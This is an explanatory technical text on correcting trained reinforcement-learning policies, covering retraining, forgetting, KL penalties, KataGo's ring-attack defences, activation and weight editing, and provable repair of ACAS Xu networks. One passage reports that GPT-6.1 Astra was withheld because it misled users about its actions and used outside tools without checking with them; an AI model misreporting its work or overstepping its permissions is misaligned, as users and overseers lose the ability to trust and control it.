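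For a single correction, continuing to train the existing policy appears to take less compute than starting again, but to reach a lower final skill. OpenAI Five used an average of roughly 40 petaflop/s-days between surgeries, about a quarter of the compute used to train Rerun. It levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. Rerun also had a simpler schedule of training settings, so the comparison does not show whether starting again caused the difference in skill.

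### Networks that stop learning

One possible cause is that networks can get worse at learning as they train. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to rely on their early experience and ignore useful later evidence, which they call the primacy bias. Many agents train repeatedly on a growing store of recorded steps. The store is small at first, so the network can overfit to it.

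Their remedy is to reset part of the agent's network at regular intervals and retrain that part on stored data that includes later experience. This consistently improved scores on Atari games and simulated control tasks. The rest of the network keeps what it has learned, so the method is a compromise between starting again and continuing.

According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have recently put less weight on early overfitting as a cause and more on three measurable changes in the network: units that stop responding, weights that keep growing, and hidden units that become too similar to one another.

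The corridor network can show how a unit stops responding. Suppose a series of bad updates moves the bias of h2 from 3 to −1, so that h2 = max(0, −1 − x). Then h2 and the derivatives for its weights are 0 at all five positions, so no later update at these positions can bring the unit back. The agent still goes right everywhere, so the damage doesn't show in its score, but the network now has only one working hidden unit for learning a correction.

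Growing weights have a milder effect, because an update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less. When hidden units are similar, the network has fewer independent quantities to combine. A developer can check for all three problems before deciding whether to continue training from existing weights.

Reusing the same data carries a related risk. Berner and colleagues found that, in short runs at the start of training, using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent. A skilled agent may be less sensitive to reuse, but it would still be unwise to correct one by training it repeatedly on a few recorded failures.

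### Staying close to the old policy

A network that can still learn the correction may lose old skills while doing so. A common safeguard is to penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. Training then maximises

E[reward] − β·KL(new, old)

where E[reward] is the average reward and KL is the divergence introduced earlier. For a single decision, it is the sum over all actions a of

new(a) · log( new(a) / old(a) )

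The number β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the old policy. If β is 0, only the reward matters. If β is very large, the policy hardly changes, so the fault stays.

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) use in *Retaining by Doing*:

new(a) is proportional to old(a) · exp(reward(a) / β)

Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. The table shows how often the best new policy takes the right action.

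| Old policy took it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% of the time | 0.003% | 0.007% | 18% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, the penalty allows an almost complete correction if the old policy occasionally took the right action, but it blocks most of the correction if the old policy almost never did. The second kind of fault is hard to correct even without a penalty, because an agent that learns from its own attempts would try the right action only about once in 100,000 decisions and so would rarely have a success to learn from. The developer may then have to show the agent what to do.

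### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to show a network what to do, trains it to reproduce answers that someone supplies. On-policy reinforcement learning instead trains the network on its own current attempts, weighting each by its reward.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning make a network forget. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot policy with seven billion weights on picking up a can. They then tested older skills, such as general knowledge for the language model and opening and closing drawers for the robot. With either method, settings that improve learning of the new task can also cause more forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings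 and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened them.

To find out why, they built a small experiment in which a network that could already recognise items of clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, which meant that many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

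A further test supports the idea that distance from the old policy matters more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's answers and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. Reinforcement learning can only change how often the network gives answers it already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can move it toward any answers it is trained on.

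*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a reason why training a network on correct examples can do damage. If any even digit is a correct answer but the examples always use 4, the network learns to prefer 4 as well as to tell even from odd. In a simple linear model, learning such a preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt earlier predictions. Training with the same reward for every correct answer does not create the preference, at least when the gradients are exact and the network starts without one.

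Mixing old examples into the new ones reduces forgetting. In another simplified model, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's weight to zero. If 20% of the examples come from the old behaviour, it keeps a weight of 20%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the old behaviour without old examples, but only because the target in this model explicitly includes that behaviour.

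Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in language models with up to eight billion weights, but they attribute this to training on the network's own attempts rather than to the penalty. Training with β = 0.05 and with β = 0 gave similar results, except for one family of models on one task. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model had written still caused considerable forgetting. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less computation than generating new answers at every step, and may be practical for a developer who can check answers automatically.

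Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, arguing that earlier experiments used tasks that were too familiar to the models or too similar to each other. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting of the earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn.

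They say this happens because the penalty compares the policies in the wrong situations. In the corridor, the gradient step meant for x = 1 changed g even more at x = 0. A penalty measured only at x = 1 doesn't count the change at x = 0. Luo and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence on the old tasks limits how far performance on those tasks can fall. A small divergence on the new task doesn't limit that fall unless the tasks are similar.

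Both findings can be true. Shenfeld and colleagues taught each model one new task and tested broad skills from its original training, while Luo and colleagues tested tasks the model had only recently learned. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they did not study reinforcement learning on older recorded experience, which is how DQN learns, so their result may not hold for the Atari agents with high policy churn.

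If the developer can still sample the old situations, the obvious answer to Luo and colleagues' objection is to measure the penalty there. For cases where the old data are gone, they propose marking the weights that moved most during training on each task and penalising later changes to them. They argue that the old behaviour is often most sensitive to these weights, and they report less forgetting with models of three sizes. The method needs saved weights from before and after the old training, because someone who has only the finished policy cannot tell which weights moved.

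### KataGo and the ring attack

A correction can preserve old skills and still be too narrow. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, is a good test because its fault is well known and easy to describe. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group and then capturing the whole ring. Humans can learn the trick and easily teach a beginner to defend against it.

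Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and the developer started a small share of these games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions that contained such rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

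For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker in only 18% of its games, so that it kept its ordinary skill, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a vision transformer from scratch to replace KataGo's usual type of network. The usual type combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly.

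They then trained new attackers against each defended version. An attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and can query its network, but has no access to the weights. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. The table gives the search in visits, KataGo's unit of search. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits, although the vision transformer needs tens of thousands to match top humans.

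| Version attacked | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, hand-made positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
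| After nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new attacker, and most of the attackers used another version of the ring. The differences between the rings, such as a longer shape or a smaller group inside, are slight to a human and hardly affect how to defend. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it saw in training, but not rings in general. The gift attack exploited a different fault. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing one stone in return.

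Training the attackers also took little computation. The gift attack needed 6% of what had gone into the version it beat, and the new ring attack needed less than 5%.

The defences still had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the new ring attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer's result shows that KataGo's type of network isn't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the program never meets an opponent that plays differently. That would explain why starting again from random weights didn't help when the program was still trained by self-play.

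Few policies face opponents that train specifically to beat them, so a narrow correction may be enough for a warehouse robot. But Go experts can carry out several of these attacks by hand, so the remaining fault also matters outside the laboratory. A developer who tested only the original attack would have concluded that the first defence had solved the problem. It is better to search for the fault again in the corrected policy. In the nine rounds, this search took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

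### GPT-6.1 Astra

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are policies too, and further training can improve one aspect of their behaviour and worsen another. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the new model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less inclined to avoid work. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without checking with them, even when that meant using outside tools in risky ways. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying a Reuters report, adds that deceptive behaviour was more common than in the previous version.

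Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting limits and continuing to work when a task gets hard. When a model is stuck, the next thing to try may be something the user has not authorised. Training that rewards persistence could therefore also encourage overstepping, a side effect of the kind described earlier, but OpenAI has not established that this is what happened.

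OpenAI is investigating the cause and, as Digital Trends reports, hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model. A base model is usually the network before the later training that shapes how it deals with users and tasks. Reusing it would keep the most general part of the training while discarding the weights that showed the problem. When a surgery failed, the OpenAI Five team similarly went back to an earlier version of the agent. Returning to an earlier version works only if the fault arose after that version.

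## Finding and changing the internal mechanism

Retraining can correct a policy even when no one knows how the network produces the fault. If researchers could find the part of the network that represents the agent's goal or plan, they might be able to change only that part and keep the agent's skills.

The corridor network has no such part, because it computes a preference from the position without representing a destination. Suppose it instead computed g(x) = p − x, where p is the position of the wall the agent is heading for, 5 for the right-hand wall and −1 for the left. Changing p from 5 to −1 would turn the agent around at all five positions. This edit also changes the agent's behavior in every state, but here the owner wants that change.

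### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this to advanced AI systems and called it retargeting the search. It takes three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process, the part that works out how to reach a goal.
3. Rewire the search so that its goal is that concept.

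Retargeting can work only if the network contains a general-purpose search that takes its goal from a place an editor can find. The network must also represent the desired goal in a form that people can recognise or write. Wentworth expects that editors would probably have to compose the goal from the network's own concepts, and repeat the retargeting during training while the search is still forming. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the network's concept of what people care about may exist but be very fuzzy. Retargeting also doesn't settle which goal to choose, and Wentworth does not consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

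Several commenters on the post doubted that trained systems contain this kind of search. They argued that comparing many plans is slow, so training favours shortcuts, and a shortcut may help with only one goal. One commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that speeds up its search with rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to collect pawns instead could keep the search, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps find a path to any destination.

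### Probing and intervention

Researchers usually look for goals and plans with probes. A probe is a simple formula, trained to predict something about the situation or the agent's future from the network's activations. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest:

score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + …

A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In the OpenAI Five example, the corridor network has an extra unit, h3 = max(0, 2 − x), whose output weight is 0. A probe could predict from h3 whether the agent is at x = 0, at x = 1 or further right, but h3 has no effect on the agent's actions.

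An intervention, which means changing an activation and observing the behaviour, would reveal this. Setting h3 to 100 changes nothing. Setting h2 to −5 at x = 1 gives g = 0.1·0 + 0.1·(−5) + 0.2 = −0.3, so the agent goes left.

That intervention also makes the correction the owner wanted. Applying it only at x = 1 preserves the old behaviour at the other four positions, which no change to a single weight could do. But the editor then needs a way to recognise x = 1, such as a line of code that checks the input before it reaches the network.

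### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depends partly on the layout. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line, even after controlling for path length.

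About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for different cheese positions and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

To test whether the network uses these channels, researchers replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure should be 0 if the channels carried only the cheese's position. A second test, averaged over all squares of 30 mazes, showed a weaker contrast. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the activations came from a maze with cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Replacing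 11 randomly chosen channels instead changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

When the researchers set just one of the 256 activations in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze.

They then removed the cheese and tried to send the agent to every square in turn. They measured the average probability, per step, of taking the direct path. On 13 × 13 mazes it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Errors compound over a path, so with a probability of 0.695 at each step, an agent completes a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, although it may still arrive by a detour.

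The edit worked best for squares near the path from the agent's starting position at the bottom left to the top right corner. It still helped for squares further from that path, but the agent was less likely to reach them. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the activations with the cheese present minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent mostly behave as if the cheese were not there. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it seek the corner less, so neither edit corrected the agent's original fault of neglecting the cheese in favour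 of the corner.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead. Two groups of researchers have looked for plans inside DRC networks, which run three layers of computation three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board.

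Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes that used the 32 activations at that square did far better than probes that used the board itself. Predictions also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which suggests that the network refines a plan over time.

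To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random vectors of similar size instead.

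| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions clearly worked, but so did some of the random vectors. The random vectors' effects on the agent's route had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points.

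Handmade levels with two obvious routes are a fairly easy test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used hard levels and a more careful edit, which makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

new h = h + w · max(0, α − w·h) / |w|²

Here w is the probe's list of weights, and w·h is the score. If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. The table compares how well each probe predicted with how often an edit based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended. F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 100. The last column counts an edit as successful if at least one of the alternative choices worked.

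| What the probe predicts | F1 | Success, average | Success, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent-direction and next-box probes predicted quite well, but editing with them had little effect, much less than their accuracy would suggest. Even edits to box directions tended to fail when the new push would have made the level unsolvable.

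In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels directly and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high activation in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

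Edits to the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best case for the earlier probe. Edits to the channels that hold only the next action succeeded about 99% of the time, but changing the next action is close to overriding the agent's output, so that result is weak evidence of control over plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how part of the network builds a plan. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path is blocked, the obstacle produces negative activations that travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps longer paths stable, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. Knowing the mechanism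 led directly to a useful weight edit, although one solved level does not show how reliable the edit is.

It is unclear whether this mechanism counts as a search in Wentworth's sense. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that works from both ends and evaluates its plans. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, and concluded, with explicitly low confidence, that it does no such search. Either way, the path-extending weights encode the moves of Sokoban. The experiments gave a box a different route, a much smaller change than giving the agent a different kind of goal.

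### Steering a team of quadrotors

Researchers designed the maze and Sokoban edits by hand. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (June 2026) trained a second policy to choose the activation edits. They didn't change the weights of the first policy, which flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals in a room with obstacles. In the main experiment, they wanted two groups of four to keep a square formation on the way.

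The method, CLAE, edits a layer with 30 activations. To separate features that superposition may have mixed together, CLAE first trains a sparse autoencoder. This small network translates the activations into another list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Its training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the latents' absolute values

The second term pushes most latents to 0 at any one moment, so that each is more likely to stand for one thing.

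The researchers then used a simple form of probing, recording flights and calculating how strongly each latent correlated with a measure of the behaviour, in this case how nearly square the group was. They repeated this on several portions of the data and scored each latent by its average correlation strength minus the standard deviation, which favours latents that correlate consistently with the behaviour. They allowed edits only to the highest-scoring latents.

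The steering policy then learned by PPO, with a reward for keeping formation and reaching the goal and a penalty for crashes. At every step it observes the robot's situation and outputs a multiplier m and an offset c for each chosen latent:

new latent = m × latent + c

The multiplier can range from 0.5 to 10 and the offset from −0.1 to 0.1. The autoencoder converts the edited latents back into 30 activations, and the rest of the original network computes the rotor thrusts from them.

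The formation error in the table is the average relative error in the distances between robots in a group.

| Method | Formation error | Episodes without collision | Robots safely at goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Autoencoder inserted, no edits | 0.284 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| CLAE, multipliers only | 0.276 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| CLAE, offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
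| Editing all 30 activations, no autoencoder | 0.797 | 66.6% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuning the original policy | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |

CLAE cut the formation error by a factor of roughly 3.2 and largely preserved navigation, although the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.5% to 1.5%. Offsets alone produced most of the improvement in formation but caused many more collisions, and multipliers alone had almost no effect. Das and colleagues had the steering policy sample its edits from a Beta distribution, which has fixed limits. When they used two versions of the more usual Gaussian distribution instead, almost every episode ended in a collision.

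With the same reward and amount of experience, fine-tuning improved the formation less than CLAE did and damaged navigation more. It was competitive at first but got worse as training went on, so stopping earlier or adding a KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

In another experiment, the quadrotors had to avoid surveillance cameras, which the original policy had never encountered. Because the network had no direct representation of camera avoidance, the researchers chose latents that correlated with sideways motion, speed and distance from obstacles. The average number of camera sightings per episode fell from 3,597 to 1,151, while the share of robots that reached their goals safely fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%.

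This result is useful, but it isn't retargeting in Wentworth's sense, because the original network had no camera-avoidance goal to find. The steering policy receives the camera information and has learned to respond to it using the first network's flying skills. The steering policy is also a trained network, so anyone who needs to correct it later has the same problem.

### Whether finding the place helps with the edit

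Researchers doing all of this work hope that finding where a network represents something will show them where to change it. The main evidence against this comes from tests on language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

Researchers can use causal tracing to locate facts in a language model. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may answer "Seattle" with 92% probability. Adding random noise to its representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to nearly 0. Researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If much of it returns, those layers presumably carry the fact.

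They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Separately, they used ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix in a chosen layer, to make the model give a false answer for each fact. If location matters, edits should work best at the layers that carry the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, the correlation between the tracing results and how well the edits worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to 0. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

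One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in a rather artificial task that added the same noise to the prompt as causal tracing does.

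Their explanation is that a model builds up a fact over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, knowing where a network carries information would not show where an edit works best. Tracing had still pointed to the last word of the subject as an important position in the prompt, and ROME does work better on average when it uses that position, so they don't conclude that tracing is useless. They warn that their results cover simple facts in two fairly small models and may not apply to other kinds of knowledge.

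The maze, Sokoban and quadrotor studies did not run an equivalent test on policies, but some of their results suggest the same conclusion. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, probes predicted about equally well from all three layers, yet edits to the box's route succeeded 56% of the time at layer 1 and 81% at layer 3. In the 2024 Sokoban study, the next-box probe was slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe but slightly less effective for editing. The camera experiment shows that an edit can succeed even when the network has no matching concept to locate.

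The best evidence for localisation comes from the 2025 Sokoban study, because the researchers chose which weights to scale up by working out what those weights compute. The quadrotor ablation is less clear evidence. Editing selected latents worked far better than editing all 30 activations, but the comparison removed both the autoencoder and the selection, so it can't separate their effects. Letting the steering policy edit an equal number of randomly chosen latents would test the selection by itself.

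A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit to a policy will work. Understanding how the weights produce the behaviour looks more useful, but the evidence for this so far comes mainly from one puzzle-playing network.

### Keeping an activation edit running

An activation edit does not change the weights, so the network computes its old activations again at the next step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the Sokoban agent, it usually found a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues had to repeat the "never" part of their edit at every step. On real quadrotors, the autoencoder and the steering policy run on board 100 times a second.

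The correction is easy to undo because switching off the edit restores the original policy. But anyone who copies only the weights gets the uncorrected policy. The added components also need testing together with the network they control, and Das and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the combined system is safe or stable.

An edit that adds the same amount in every state is an exception because it is equivalent to changing a bias, as Mini and colleagues point out about their vectors. In the corridor, adding −7 to h2 at every position has the same effect as lowering the output bias by 0.7. The agent would go left at x = 1, but also at every other position.

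## Computing a weight change from an equation

An activation edit needs extra code that runs alongside the network. An editor can instead correct the weights without more training, by specifying the outputs the network should give on chosen inputs and solving for the weight change that produces them. In the corridor this takes only school algebra, because g is linear in the output weights of h1 and h2 and the output bias.

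### Three edits to the corridor

Suppose the owner wants to lower g(1) by 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1. At x = 1, h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, so the changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ to the three output numbers must satisfy

0·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + 1·Δ₃ = −0.5

Many changes satisfy this. Editors usually take the minimum-norm one, which has the smallest sum of squares, because a small change should disturb the rest of the policy less. Here that change is (0, −0.2, −0.1). It is proportional to the earlier gradient step and has the same side effect of making the agent also go left at x = 0.

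The obvious remedy is to add a second condition, 3·Δ₂ + Δ₃ = 0, which keeps g(0) at 0.5. The smallest change that satisfies both conditions is (0, 0.5, −1.5).

| x | Original g | Lower g(1) | Lower g(1), hold g(0) | Right sign in all five states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.1 |

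The second edit protects x = 0 but reverses the agent at x = 2, 3 and 4. It is also seven times as large as the first. The hidden units have nearly the same activations at x = 0 as at x = 1, so only a large change can lower the preference at x = 1 without also lowering it at x = 0.

The owner cannot keep all four other preferences at their exact old values, because that would force all three changes to be 0. But each preference only needs to have the right sign. For g to be positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, the bias must lie between −3 times and −2 times the output weight of h2. An output weight of 0.4 for h2 and a bias of −1 meet this condition. The output weight of h1 must then exceed 0.6 to keep g(2) positive, so 0.7 works. These numbers give the last column of the table, where all five actions are right.

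Even this edit protects only the states on the list. The agent now goes left at every position between 0.5 and about 1.67, including x = 1.1, where the owner probably wants it to, and x = 1.6, which nobody considered.

### ACAS Xu

Engineers have faced the same problem with ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It chooses among five advisories: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the value of each advisory by dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation directly instead of learning by trial and error, and stored the results in a table. Even after thinning, the table covered 120 million states and held 600 million numbers. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), it took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft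 computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Training on ordinary squared error preserved only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories, because the two best advisories often have almost equal values. They then gave extra weight to errors that could change the best advisory, which raised the figure to 90–94%. The network smoothed out the table and did better than it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the network had no separate entry for each advisory that someone could overwrite if the advisory was wrong.

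*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) looked for wrong advisories in a later version, which had 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. The program takes a property that a network should have and searches a whole region of inputs for a violation. Once every unit is set to on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, but 300 units allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex leaves most units undecided as long as possible, and in practice it has to try both settings for only a few at a time. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the region, barring rounding errors.

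Some properties held in every network tested. One was that the system never reports "no conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. A verifier can only check a network against a written property, so a failed check may mean that the property needs correcting.

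The eighth property requires that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network either continues that turn or reports no conflict. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which one network did neither and disagreed with the table. Katz and colleagues planned to fix the fault by retraining.

### Provable repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, computed a repair for that fault instead. They wrote the wanted behaviour as linear inequalities, as in the corridor's last edit, and used linear programming, a standard procedure, to find the smallest weight change that satisfies them all.

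Computing a weight change from an equation is straightforward for an output layer. It is harder for a hidden layer because changing a weight there alters both how strongly a unit responds and the point where the unit switches on, so the output doesn't vary linearly with the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by keeping two copies of the network. One, which never changes, only determines which units are on, while the other holds the edited weights and computes the values. With the switching points fixed, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer.

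In the corridor, changing the hidden layer alone can now make g(1) negative, because activations in the second copy can be negative. If h2 becomes −1.5 − 0.6x wherever the original h2 was on, g is 0.05, −0.01 and 0.03 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and keeps its old values at 3 and 4. But the result is no longer an ordinary network, and g jumps at x = 3.

With fixed switching points, an editor can also repair whole regions. The network is linear between adjacent switching points, so if a condition holds at both ends of a stretch between them, it holds everywhere in that stretch. To make the corridor agent go left everywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, an editor needs to check only 0.8, 1.2 and the switching point at 1.

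The method either returns the smallest weight change to the chosen layer that meets every listed condition or proves that no change to that layer can meet them all. The smallest change in weights is not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour, and the corridor's first edit was also the smallest in weights.

The method could handle only two-dimensional regions, but the ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices that contained violations, using more than 150,000 key points. A linear program cannot express a constraint that allows either of two advisories, so at each point they required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher. This worked only for the last layer. The table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version of fine-tuning that changes one layer, penalises large changes and stops early.

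| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning | Cautious fine-tuning, last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults left, of 5,466 outside the repaired slices | 290 | 216 | 0 |
| Correct points lost, of 5,466 | 0 | 650 | Under 1% |
| Sampled points wrong on the repaired slices (3 before) | 0 | 181 | 10 to 50 |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes | Under 3 seconds |

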